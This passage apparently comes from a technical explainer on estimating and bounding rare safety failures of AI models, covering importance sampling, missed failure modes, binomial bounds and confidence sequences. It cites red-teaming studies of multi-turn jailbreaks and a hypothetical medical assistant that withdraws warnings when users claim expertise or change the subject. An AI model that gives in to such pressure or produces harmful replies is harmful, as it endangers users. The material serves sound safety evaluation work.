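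With 10,000 draws, the tester sees about 5,000 failures, all with small weights. The estimate is 0.000032, six times too low, and the relative error calculated from the sample is 2.1%. About one test in seven billion would include a draw from the lower region. Estimates from such tests would average about one million, which is impossible for a probability, but they make the long-run average correct.

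| | Proposal centred on 4 | Equal mix of proposals centred on 4 and −3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 10,000 draws | About 5,000 | About 5,000 |
| Typical estimate | 0.000032 | 0.000191 |
| Relative error calculated from the sample | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Actual relative error | 126,000 times the true value | 2.5% |

Both proposals look equally good when judged by the number of failures and the calculated error. According to the theorem, as γ grows and failures become rarer, the actual relative error (which Arief and colleagues define as the variance of one draw divided by the squared probability) grows exponentially. If the sample size grows only polynomially, the estimate approaches the probability of the upper region alone, and the relative error calculated from the sample almost always grows only polynomially.

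Direct sampling would expose the mistake here. In 100,000 ordinary draws, the tester would expect three failures if the estimate were right, but would see about 19. For much rarer failures, that check requires too many draws to be practical.

### When a missed mode does no harm

A missed mode matters only if it contributes much of the total failure probability. If the lower region began at −4.4 instead of −3.6, the estimate would be 15% too low, and if it began at −6, only 0.003% too low. Even then, the actual error would be more than 100,000 times the true value, because an extremely improbable draw could have a very large weight.

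Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that variance is too strict a standard. They show that, under standard assumptions, a proposal aimed only at the most probable failures gives a good estimate with high probability at realistic sample sizes. This helps with complex systems, where finding every failure mode may be impossible. But the tester has to know that the modes found are the most probable ones. Bai and colleagues warn about underestimation and consider it safer to include all modes where possible.

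### Two ways to make the assistant give in

Suppose the medical assistant sometimes withdraws a warning after the user claims medical expertise, or after the user changes the subject and returns to the original one several turns later. Under the user model, 20 conversations in a million include the claim of expertise and 80 include the change of subject and return. The assistant withdraws the warning in one in ten of each, so the failure rate is 10 in a million, or one in 100,000.

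A tester trains an adversary, which finds the expertise route. The resulting proposal follows that route in half of all conversations and the subject-change route in one in a million. In a test of 2,000 conversations, about 100 fail, each with a weight of 0.00004. The estimate is two in a million with a relative error of about 10%, but the true rate is five times higher.

About one test in 5,000 would include a failure on the subject-change route. The failed conversation would have a weight of 80 and raise the estimate to 4%, 4,000 times the true rate. The tester might well discard it as an error, and it could be a judge's false alarm. But if the transcript shows a real failure, it is the only evidence of the mode that causes most failures.

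Proposals fitted to observed failures can easily miss a failure mode, because they become more likely to produce failures like those already found. In a two-dimensional test problem with two modes, Arief and colleagues gave the cross-entropy method a proposal with only one peak. It found one mode and gave estimates about 50% too low, with a reported relative error below 5% in all but the rarest setting. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method worked well when its proposal could have two peaks, but a tester has to allow for the second peak before knowing that a second mode exists.

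### How many samples a proposal needs

The required sample size depends on how far the proposal is from the distribution of actual failures. Let p_A(τ) = p(τ)/m be the probability of a trajectory given that it fails. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between this distribution and the proposal q is

D = Σ p_A(τ) × log( p_A(τ) / q(τ) ), summed over failures,

using natural logarithms. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that an accurate estimate needs about e^D samples, provided that the logarithm in the formula is close to its average for most failures. The required number therefore grows exponentially with the divergence. For the ideal proposal, D is 0 and one sample is enough. For direct sampling, D is log(1/m), so the required number is of the order of 1/m.

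In the earlier example, the user objects with probability 30% at each turn. Suppose a proposal raises this to 64%. If the objections are unrelated to the failure, each changed turn adds about 0.24 to D and multiplies the required sample by 1.27. Changing 20 turns multiplies it by about 117, and changing 40 turns by about 14,000.

The divergence also separates the harmful missed mode from the harmless one. When the lower region begins at −6, e^D is about 4, so a modest sample is enough. When it begins at −3.6, e^D is about 350 billion, but even that many draws would have only a 0.5% chance of reaching the lower region. The rule fails here because the logarithms form two widely separated clusters, one for each region, and their average isn't typical of either cluster.

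Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, give an exact condition that covers such cases. As failures become rarer, the ratio of the estimate to the true value approaches 1 if and only if p_A(τ)/q(τ) becomes negligible compared with the sample size for almost all failures, weighted by their real probability. In the lower region, p_A/q is typically in the tens of trillions, so the sample must be much larger than that. Beh and colleagues also show that seeing more and more failures is necessary but not sufficient for an accurate estimate.

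With too few samples, the method in effect estimates the probability of a smaller event. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) shows that, for sums of independent random quantities, the estimate approaches the probability of the part of the failure region that the sample can reach. That part grows with the sample size, so the estimate tends to rise towards the true value. A tester who plots the estimate against the sample size may see it jump upwards as new failure modes appear in the sample. With the lower region at −3.6, however, the curve would almost certainly stay flat for trillions of draws.

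### Tuning, stopping and normalising

Choosing a proposal using the same conversations that later provide the estimate introduces bias. Suppose a tester runs five proposals, each with a 30% chance of producing a conversation from an important second mode. Such a conversation has a large weight, which raises both the estimate and its calculated error. If the tester reports the result with the smallest calculated error, that result will include no conversation from the second mode 99.8% of the time, compared with 70% for a proposal chosen in advance.

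As with tree search, the remedy is to freeze the proposal and draw new samples from it, as Angell and colleagues do. New samples remove the selection bias, but they don't help if the chosen proposal hardly ever produces the second mode.

Stopping as soon as a failure appears biases the estimate upwards. If a tester samples directly until the first failure and divides one by the number of conversations, the estimate for a true rate of one in 100,000 is on average 11.5 times the true rate, because some tests happen to find a failure very early. A tester who stops after a set number of failures, r, can instead use (r − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the total number of conversations. This estimate is unbiased when r is at least 2. For example, if the tenth failure comes in conversation 900,001, the estimate is 9/900,000, or one in 100,000.

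Stopping when the calculated error looks small tends to bias the estimate downwards, because the error often looks smallest just before a heavily weighted failure is drawn. Choi and Glynn warn about this kind of early stopping. With the proposal centred on 4, a tester who stops at a calculated relative error of 5% would finish after about 1,800 draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a more general result about stopping when the estimated variance falls below a fixed limit. For any limit, there is a sample size by which the test will probably have stopped, however difficult the problem is. Their bound on that sample size is astronomically large, so the result is a theoretical objection to the stopping rule and doesn't predict when a real test would stop.

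Normalising means dividing the total weight of the failures by the total weight of all sampled conversations instead of by N. It is useful when the tester knows the weights only up to a constant factor. The total weight should be close to N, but most of it comes from ordinary conversations, which a proposal aimed at failures rarely produces. If every sampled conversation fails, as with the ideal proposal, the normalised estimate is 100%.

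The frozen policy from the tree search example is a less extreme case. It chooses the critical objection with probability 0.8 at each of three turns, and the true failure probability is one in a million. In a test of 100 conversations, there is a 45% chance that every conversation contains at least one critical objection. The weights then add up to about 3 instead of 100, so the normalised estimate is about 34 times too high. The ordinary estimate from the same conversations would be about right.

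### Replies that the proposal cannot produce

If the proposal gives some failures zero probability, drawing more samples will not find them. Common sampling settings for language models have this effect. For example, top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95%, and gives all others zero probability.

Suppose a tester uses a setting that excludes some tokens for the proposal but not for the original model, and at each token the original has a 1% chance of choosing one the proposal excludes. The proposal can then produce only 37% of the original's 100-token replies, weighted by probability. If it excludes the same share of harmful replies, the estimate will stay 63% too low however many replies the tester draws.

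Top-p sampling can also cause overestimates. Removing 5% of the probability at each step makes each remaining token slightly more likely. If the tester computes the weights from the proposal's original token probabilities, every weight for a 100-token reply will be about 169 times too large.

Angell and colleagues require the proposal to be able to produce every reply that the original model can. Giving the original model some weight in the blend of token probabilities guarantees this, as long as the tester doesn't truncate the blend afterwards. Simulated users need the same safeguard. If the proposal never lets a user change the subject, the test will miss any failure that depends on a subject change.

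### An estimate of 5 in a trillion

Angell and colleagues estimate that Phi-4's reply to one request has a 5 × 10⁻¹² probability of being harmful. Such a low figure can be hard to check. If it is correct, 10,000 direct samples have about a one-in-20-million chance of containing a harmful reply. If the true probability is a million times higher, they still have a 95% chance of containing none. A direct sample without failures therefore provides almost no evidence about which figure is right. Confirming the estimate to within 10% would take about 20 trillion replies.

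The estimate may be right, but a proposal that found one improbable way to comply and missed a more probable one would also give a very low figure. For the same request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero, although one rewording had an estimated probability of 14%. A zero from importance sampling means only that the judge flagged none of the proposal's replies. Angell and colleagues also checked the rewordings with the highest estimates by direct sampling, and the results agreed. This supports the method for relatively common failures but leaves its lowest estimates untested.

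### What the diagnostics miss

The effective sample size is closely related to the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared weight minus 1. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) uses this divergence to study the required sample size. For the proposal centred on 4, the failing draws have an effective sample size of about 1,800, which looks large enough. A failure mode that the sample never reaches cannot lower this number, because it contributes no weights.

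Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest a different check, which averages the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples and accepts the sample size if that average is below a limit such as 1%. In a coin-tossing example, the largest weight showed that small samples were inadequate, while the estimated standard error was misleading. The largest share among the failing draws from the proposal centred on 4 is only about 0.1%.

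If the tester includes the safe draws, a single draw usually supplies more than a tenth of the total weight, so the sample fails the check. But the draws and their weights would be the same if the lower region began at −6, in which case the estimate would be nearly perfect. The tester can learn from the weights of all draws that the proposal neglects part of the ordinary distribution, but not whether that part contains failures.

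The largest weight can also look fine when the sample is far too small. In a counterexample adapted from Chatterjee and Diaconis, a proposal picks evenly among a million scripted conversations, while real users follow one script half the time and the others equally often. A sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of missing that one script. All the sampled weights are then equal, so the largest is only 0.01% of the total. The average weight would be 0.5 instead of 1, which is a useful warning, but a good proposal that leaves out safe conversations on purpose can trigger the same warning.

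Disagreement between estimates from different proposals is more informative than agreement, since two proposals built from the same adversary or the same list of known attacks may miss the same mode. Arief and colleagues simulated a self-driving car following another vehicle whose acceleration changed at random 15 times in a minute. Multilevel splitting and the cross-entropy method with a single-peaked proposal gave stable estimates, but two other methods gave higher ones. Because those two methods could also miss failures, Arief and colleagues judged that the lower estimates were too low. A tester can also combine the proposals and use each conversation's probability under the mixture to weight it, so that each proposal covers modes the others miss.

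Testers can check the whole procedure, from search to estimate, by planting failures whose probability they know. For example, they could count a conversation as a failure whenever the simulated user chooses three particular types of message in a row. If the user model gives each a probability of 0.01, the procedure should estimate a probability of one in a million. Yang and colleagues tested transition path sampling this way, using events of known probability, and found estimates of zero that the usual check could have missed. But testers can plant only the kinds of failure they think of, and a method that finds three scripted messages may still miss a failure that comes from a gradual change of subject.

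### A deliberately conservative estimate

Arief and colleagues address this problem by estimating the probability of a larger region that is certain to contain every failure. The result may be too high, but a missed failure mode cannot make it too low. The method requires a geometric assumption called orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if one input causes a failure, any input at least as extreme in every respect also causes one.

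Suppose a car's only disturbances are how hard the vehicle ahead brakes and how far a sensor overestimates the gap. If the car avoids a collision with braking of 6 metres per second squared and a sensor error of 2 metres, the assumption implies that it also avoids one at 4 metres per second squared and 1 metre. One safe simulation therefore clears a whole rectangle of milder conditions. The method then has four steps:

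1. Run any search and label each simulation as safe or failed.
2. Join the rectangles below all the safe points. Treat everything outside them as a possible failure.
3. Train a neural network to separate safe points from failures, then move its threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the rectangles. This gives a smoother boundary.
4. Find the most probable point in each part of the possible failure region, and use a mixture of proposals centred on those points to estimate the region's total probability.

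The third step keeps the number of proposals manageable. In the car-following test, the boundary made directly from rectangles needed 5,644 proposals and the learned boundary needed 42. Arief and colleagues report that, in one setting, assessing whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸ would take about 1,000 simulations and 400 seconds with the learned boundary, compared with 3.7 months for direct sampling. The bound is looser but still valid if the classifier is poor or the search finds few safe points near the true boundary.

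The guarantee also assumes normally distributed inputs. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends it to other distributions whose extreme values are sufficiently improbable. Neither version applies directly to text, because messages are discrete and have no natural order. For example, nobody can say whether claiming to be a nurse is more or less extreme than changing the subject.

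Even when a factor's values can be ordered, its effect on failure may not be monotonic. The effect of the number of objections is close to monotonic, because a conversation that has failed by the fifth objection has also failed by the sixth. But a more forceful objection may make the assistant repeat its warning more firmly, and a claim to be a senior doctor may prompt it to ask for details it would not request after a vaguer claim.

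The assistant's replies also vary randomly between runs. If it gives in to a message 10% of the time, one safe run doesn't show that the message is safe, let alone every milder one. A judge that misses a failure has the same effect, because a single wrong label would mark a whole rectangle as safe even though it contains failures, and the upper bound would no longer hold.

Arief and colleagues suggest testers could train a model to map inputs into a space where the assumption holds. For conversations, the mapping would have to put every failure in the right order, including failures reached by routes no search has found. Testers could check the mapping only against the failures already found.

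## What testing can bound

The conservative method of Arief and colleagues doesn't carry over directly to text, but a tester can still get an upper confidence bound on the failure rate by drawing conversations from the user model and counting failures. The tester doesn't need to know how the assistant fails, so the bound covers failure modes that nobody has thought of. The difficulty is that this takes many conversations.

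### No failures in n conversations

Suppose a tester runs n independent conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure probability is m, the chance of this result is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This is the rule of three, used earlier to bound the failures a judge had missed. It is accurate even for small tests. For 50 conversations, the exact bound is 5.8% and the rule gives 6%.

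If the test finds failures, the bound is the highest failure probability that would still produce that many or fewer at least 5% of the time.

| Failures found | 95% upper bound | Bound after 300,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.0 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.6 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.1 in 100,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 3.5 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 5.7 in 100,000 |

A test of 10,000 conversations with no failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate of three in 10,000, which is 30 times the medical assistant's true rate. A service with 25 to 40 million health conversations a day could meet that bound and still wrongly withdraw 7,500 to 12,000 warnings a day.

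Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 takes 300,000 conversations without a failure. That is far fewer than the 10 million needed to estimate the rate with a relative error of 10%, but an assistant is likely to pass only if its failure rate is well below the bound. An assistant that fails on average once in 100,000 conversations has a 5% chance of passing, and one that fails once in a million has a 74% chance. To have a 90% chance, an assistant must fail no more than about once in 2.8 million conversations.

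The 95% means that, whatever the true failure rate, at most 5% of such tests give a bound below it. It doesn't mean that a particular assistant's failure rate has a 95% chance of being below its bound, because that also depends on how plausible a high rate was before the test. The bound also assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the bound from a test with no flags doubles to 6/n.

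### 275 million miles without a death

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

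Waymo's driverless cars have since covered a similar distance. *Fortune* reported in November that the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes far fewer miles. Even with no deaths in 270 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, about the human rate.

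Waymo's claim is based on driving in ordinary traffic, where a crash counted whether or not an engineer had imagined its cause. A search that finds no collision in 270 million simulated miles can't support the same claim, because those miles were selected by the search. But Waymo's driving only covers the roads, weather and software versions involved. For an assistant, the equivalent is conversations with real users or with a user model that represents them well.

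### Fifty conversations per test

In work presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Wang and colleagues used binomial intervals to certify the risk of harmful replies in conversations of several turns. They started from 68 harmful goals, 28 in chemistry and biology and 40 in cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote related but less harmful questions, and the researchers kept 100 of them. They then built a graph that links two questions if their meanings are similar but not nearly identical. A simulated user picks a sequence of questions in one of four ways:

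- It picks questions at random, ignoring the links. Each question has a 20% chance of coming with a jailbreak, a text designed to get around the model's refusals.
- It follows the links, and the conversation can end at any question.
- It follows the links, but the last question must be close to the harmful goal.
- It adapts, tending to move towards the goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal.

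For each combination of goal, model and user, the researchers drew 50 sequences and had GPT-4o judge whether any reply revealed the harmful information. They calculated two-sided 95% intervals with the Clopper-Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities. The table shows the median interval limits for the cybercrime goals.

| Model | Random questions, some with jailbreaks | Adaptive user |
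|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1% | 0.0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

The method is good at showing that a risk is high. Fifty conversations are enough to show that DeepSeek-R1 gives harmful replies to most sequences of random questions with jailbreaks. In 157 of its 160 cybercrime tests, the lower limit on its failure rate in conversation was more than five percentage points above its failure rate on the same questions asked separately.

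Fifty conversations reveal very little about low risk. Nova Premier's interval of 0.0% to 7.1% matches 50 conversations without a failure. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/50), or 7.1%, while the one-sided limit is 5.8%. A model that fails once in 20 conversations and one that fails once in a billion could both get this result. For chemistry and biology, Claude Sonnet 4 had a median interval of 0.1% to 10.6% with all four users, which corresponds to one failure in 50 conversations.

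Pooling the tests would tighten the upper bound on a model's average failure rate across the goals. If the model had no failures in any of the 40 cybercrime tests for one type of user, those 2,000 conversations would give a one-sided bound of 0.15%. The bound for each individual goal would stay at 5.8%.

The intervals apply only to the simulated users that the researchers designed. On the same chemistry and biology goals, DeepSeek-R1's interval was 55% to 82% for random questions with jailbreaks and 22% to 50% for linked questions that could end anywhere. Each interval is also based on GPT-4o's verdicts. With 68 goals, four simulated users and six models, there are 1,632 intervals, and at 95% confidence, up to about 80 of them could miss the true value.

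### A hundred replies to the same prompt

Repeated-sampling tests run a small number of prompts many times each. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared two ways of testing four models on 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. With three replies per prompt, as in a typical benchmark, average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99. Broadwater then collected 100 replies per prompt at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable token almost every time.

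For every model, fewer prompts had a perfect record over 100 replies than over three. Some decline was likely, since more replies give more chances to fail. The failure rate also depended heavily on the definition of failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful replies and failures to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
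| Those and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

These rates are high enough for 9,000 replies per model to measure them well. The design is much weaker for rare failures. If a prompt gets 100 safe replies, the upper bound on its failure rate is still 3%. Broadwater suggests that estimates settle after 20 to 50 replies, but if all of those were safe, the bound would be 14% to 6%. Even 9,000 safe replies would not support a bound of 3/9,000 for new prompts. If each prompt either always fails or never does, the test provides only 90 independent observations, one per prompt, and the bound is about 3.3%. Broadwater acknowledges that correlated replies would make the calculated uncertainty too small.

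The method is based on accelerated testing in electronics, where engineers run components hot so that they fail sooner. The engineers can predict failures under normal conditions only if they know how heat changes the failure rate. For language models, Broadwater applies stress by raising the temperature setting, which makes word choice more random. In a preliminary test, Gemma's failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. But in the main test, GPT-OSS-20B's rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. A tester therefore can't convert results from a stressed setting into a bound for the normal one without measuring both.

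### Bounds on the time to failure

Some methods predict how many replies or turns will pass before the first failure. If replies are independent and each fails with probability 1 in 100,000, the first failure comes after 100,000 replies on average. But it has a 10% chance of coming within the first 10,500 replies, approximately, which makes the correct 90% lower bound about 10,500.

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, calculate such a bound for each prompt. They first train a model to predict the number of replies before an unsafe one. They then correct its predictions on a separate set of prompts:

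1. Before generating any replies to a prompt, set the maximum number to generate. This limit can be random and can depend on the prompt, but not on the replies.
2. Generate replies until one is unsafe or the limit is reached.
3. Keep the prompts whose limit was high enough to check the predicted bound, and weight each by one divided by its chance of getting such a limit.
4. Choose the highest bounds for which the weighted share of prompts that failed too early is at most 10%.

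The guarantee holds even if the prediction model is poor or the replies to a prompt depend on each other. However, it requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the test prompts. It also applies only to prompts on average, so one prompt in ten may fail earlier than its bound. In the medical example, only one conversation in 10,000 contains a warning and a persistent objector, so all such conversations could fall in that tenth.

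Large weights also weaken the guarantee. With n calibration prompts, a largest weight of γ and a tolerance δ for unlucky calibration data, the guaranteed share can fall short of 90% by

√( (2γ² + 5) / n × log(1/δ) ).

With 5,000 prompts, a largest weight of 10 and a tolerance of 5%, the theorem guarantees coverage of 55%, 35 percentage points below 90%. Actual coverage may be much closer to 90%.

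*How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, 2026) applies the approach to multi-turn attacks. A later paper, *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026), extends the work to tasks that arrive one after another. Its method gives an upper bound on the number of steps an agent needs to succeed, and updates the bound after each task. When a user stops a task early, the method continues it in a sandbox with some probability, then weights the result by one divided by that probability. The method remains unbiased even if its prediction of the missing results is wrong.

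This guarantee is also an average over the whole sequence of tasks and includes a margin for statistical uncertainty. If the chance of continuing can be as low as 10%, that margin alone is about 25 percentage points after 1,000 tasks at 95% confidence. Methods of this kind can show that predictions hold for most tasks or prompts, but they can't establish a failure rate as low as one in 100,000.

Other studies estimate the time to failure without guaranteeing a bound. In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) analyzes the time to a successful jailbreak the way medical researchers analyze survival times. Li and colleagues did the same for incorrect answers under repeated challenges.

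### Failures that the proposal never reaches

A tester might try to tighten the bound by combining ordinary conversations with conversations from a proposal that produces many failures. Suppose each conversation comes from the ordinary user model with probability a and from the proposal otherwise. Let B be the set of failures that the proposal can't produce, and let m_B be their total probability in ordinary use.

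A conversation from the mixture is in B with probability a × m_B. The chance that none of n conversations is in B is therefore (1 − a × m_B)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

m_B ≈ 3 / (a × n).

With 10,000 conversations and a = 0.1, the mixture gives a bound of 0.003 on unseen failures. This is ten times worse than the 0.0003 from the same number of ordinary conversations, because only about 1,000 of the mixture's conversations are ordinary and the other 9,000 provide no information about B.

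No analysis of the same data can remove this limit. Two assistants could behave identically except in one group of conversations that the proposal never produces, where one always fails and the other never does. Their tests would produce the same data unless an ordinary draw landed in that group. If the group's probability is just under 0.003, there is more than a 5% chance that no draw lands there. A method that reported a bound below the group's probability when no draw lands there would be wrong too often when testing the assistant that fails.

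In the earlier example with two ways to make the medical assistant give in, the proposal almost never produced the change of subject. A test of 10,000 conversations with a = 0.1 would usually still give an estimate of about two failures in a million, but unseen routes could add as many as 3,000 failures in a million. To lower that bound to ten in a million, the tester needs 300,000 ordinary conversations, however good the proposal is. The proposal is useful for measuring known failures and checking whether a fix worked.

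The tester must choose between the user model and the proposal once per conversation, which caps every weight at 1/a. Mixing at every token gives no useful guarantee for long texts, as with the weights discussed earlier. Even if the ordinary model has a 99% share at each token, a conversation with 2,000 mixed tokens could keep only about two billionths of its ordinary probability. This factor would replace a in the formula for m_B and make the bound useless.

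Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use the 1/a cap to calculate an upper bound from weighted results. If each of N draws counts as its weight when it fails and zero when it doesn't, the 95% bound is

average + √( 2V × log(40) / N ) + 7 × log(40) / ( 3a × (N − 1) ),

where V is the sample variance of these values and log is the natural logarithm. The middle term shrinks when a good proposal makes the results less variable. The last term depends only on a and the number of draws.

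The test of the weighted bound used a simulated quadrotor that has to stay within a range of heights. The ordinary distribution supplied 85% of the draws, and the other 15% came from a region where a learned model predicted failures. The true failure probability was about 1.37%. With a million simulations and a 99.9999% confidence level, the weighted bound was 1.38% and the ordinary binomial bound was 1.43%. Some failures fell outside the learned region, but the ordinary draws still covered them.

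The advantage disappears when failures are very rare. If the test finds no failures, only the last term remains, about 8.6/(a × N). That is always more than the 3/N from a direct test of the same size that also finds none. For N = 10,000 and a = 0.1, the term is 0.0086. With this formula, a weighted test needs at least 860,000 draws to certify a rate of one in 100,000.

### Stronger bounds from further assumptions

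A bound can be tighter if the tester assumes something about how the assistant behaves, but some assumptions tighten it very little. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) bounds the risk of a whole task by adding up the bounds for its steps, which works however the steps depend on each other. A tighter version multiplies the probabilities of getting through each step, but it needs a bound for each step that still holds after all the earlier steps have gone well. The paper doesn't verify that condition in its experiments. For rare failures, the two versions give nearly the same result. With a bound of 0.1% on each of ten turns, adding gives 1% and multiplying gives 0.996%.

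*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) makes larger assumptions to put a lower bound on the probability that a model stays safe for k turns against an attacker who adapts to its replies. If the worst-case chance of staying safe is p at each turn, the bound is pᵏ. With p = 0.95, the bound is about 60% after ten turns and 8% after 50.

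To improve on the simple bound, they sort conversations into clusters of similar meaning. They estimate the worst-case chance that a turn stays safe within each cluster and when moving between clusters, then multiply these chances along the most dangerous path. In their example, the worst-case chance is 0.9 for any turn, 0.98 within a cluster and 0.7 for a move between clusters. For a 20-turn conversation with three moves, the simple lower bound on the chance that the whole conversation stays safe is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, and the cluster bound is 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or 24%.

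A further assumption, safety persistence, is that there is a probability of at least β at each turn that the conversation stays safe and keeps at least a fixed fraction of its distance from the nearest unsafe conversation. The probability of staying safe for k turns is then at least βᵏ.

The resulting bounds for six models are far from certifying low risk. GPT-4o had the best bounds, with at least a 55% chance of staying safe for five turns and 32% for ten. In tests with scripted attacks that gradually became more harmful, it stayed safe for five turns 78% of the time and for ten turns 62% of the time. The paper presents these higher rates as confirmation that the bounds hold, but a bound that is wrong for a stronger attack could pass the same test. The scripts didn't adapt to the model's replies, although the guarantee is supposed to cover attackers who do.

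One reported comparison doesn't fit the formulas. The bound that combines clusters with persistence equals the cluster bound multiplied by β once for every move between clusters, so it can't be higher than the cluster bound. But for LLaMA-2 at five turns, the paper reports 0.36 for the combined bound and 0.34 for the cluster bound, so the two figures can't both come from the same estimates.

The sample size also limits the certificate. The researchers used 100 samples per cluster, and even if all 100 were safe, the 95% lower bound on the probability of safety would be about 97% for one turn and 74% over ten. Certifying a failure probability of at most one in 100,000 over ten turns would require a bound of one in a million per turn, and each cluster would then need 3 million samples, all of them safe. That is as many replies as in 300,000 ten-turn conversations.

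The table sets the assumptions of this certificate beside those of the other bounds.

| Assumption | Bound that needs it | Can a tester check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations are independent draws from a stated user model | Rule of three, weighted bounds | Yes, because the tester's own program draws them |
| New prompts resemble the test prompts | Davidov and colleagues' time to failure | For past prompts only |
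| The attacker changes at most five characters of each expected message | Compositional certificate | Yes, but ordinary users will break it |
| Clusters don't overlap | Compositional certificate without a penalty | Yes, by calculation |
| The estimated chance of staying safe holds for every conversation in a cluster | Compositional certificate | No. Samples can disprove it but not prove it |
| Safety persistence holds in every safe conversation | Persistence bound | No, for the same reason |

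The limit on character changes matters most for the medical assistant. It covers a patient who misspells a medicine's name, but not one who claims to be a nurse. Liu, Chong and colleagues state that their formal guarantee doesn't extend to attacks that change a message's meaning. They also note that they built the clusters from safe conversations, so these may not include situations an attacker creates.

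### Tests that can stop at any time

The exact binomial bound assumes that the tester fixes the number of conversations in advance, but testers often look at the results as they arrive. Suppose a tester wants to show that the medical assistant fails less than once in 100,000 conversations. The tester plans 300,000 conversations, but one of them fails. According to the binomial formula, one failure in 474,000 conversations would be enough, so the tester continues. After a second failure, the target becomes 630,000, and after a third, 775,000.

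An assistant with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 conversations has a 5% chance of passing the original test and about an 11% chance of passing at one of these four points. If the tester could keep extending the test without limit, the assistant would eventually pass.

A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It gives a new bound after every conversation, with at least a 95% chance that all of the bounds are correct. The tester can then stop at any time, for any reason.

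One way to build it is to keep a running score for each failure rate that the tester might want to rule out. For a limit of one in 100,000, the score starts at 1 and compares that limit with a lower rate, such as one in a million:

- After a conversation without a failure, multiply the score by (1 − 0.000001) / (1 − 0.00001), which is slightly more than 1.
- After a failure, multiply it by 0.000001 / 0.00001, or 0.1.

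If the true rate is exactly one in 100,000, these changes balance and the expected score stays at 1, and if the rate is higher, the expected score falls. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a score of this kind has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the score reaches 20, the tester can rule out a true rate of one in 100,000 or higher with 95% confidence. Repeating this for every possible limit gives the full sequence of bounds.

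The table shows how many conversations it takes to rule out a rate of one in 100,000 or more.

| Failures so far | Number of conversations fixed in advance | Tester can stop at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 333,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 589,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 845,000 |

Being able to stop at any point requires 11% more conversations if there are no failures and about a third more if there are two. The increase depends on the comparison rate. With a comparison rate of zero, the score reaches 20 after 300,000 conversations without a failure, the same number as under the rule of three. A tester who reports a bound only while there are no failures can therefore use 3/n at any point. But with this comparison rate, a single failure sets the score to zero permanently.

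A confidence sequence doesn't protect against discarding a failed run and starting again. Even if the developer changes the assistant after each failure, repeated attempts make it more likely that a version will pass by luck. If 20 versions each have a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 conversations, the chance that at least one completes 300,000 conversations without a failure is 64%. To keep the overall chance of passing a version with that failure rate at 5%, the developer could allow each version a 0.25% chance, which doubles the requirement to about 600,000 conversations without a failure per version.

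## What coverage claims mean

Showing that an assistant fails less than once in 100,000 conversations takes at least 300,000 test conversations, so many testers instead report coverage, the share of some set that their tests reached. Coverage of 98% leaves 2% of the set untested, but whether that 2% carries only 2% of the risk depends on what the tester counted.

### Four meanings of coverage

Testers of conversations use the word for four different quantities:

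- the share of categories in a taxonomy, such as a list of attack techniques, that the tests included
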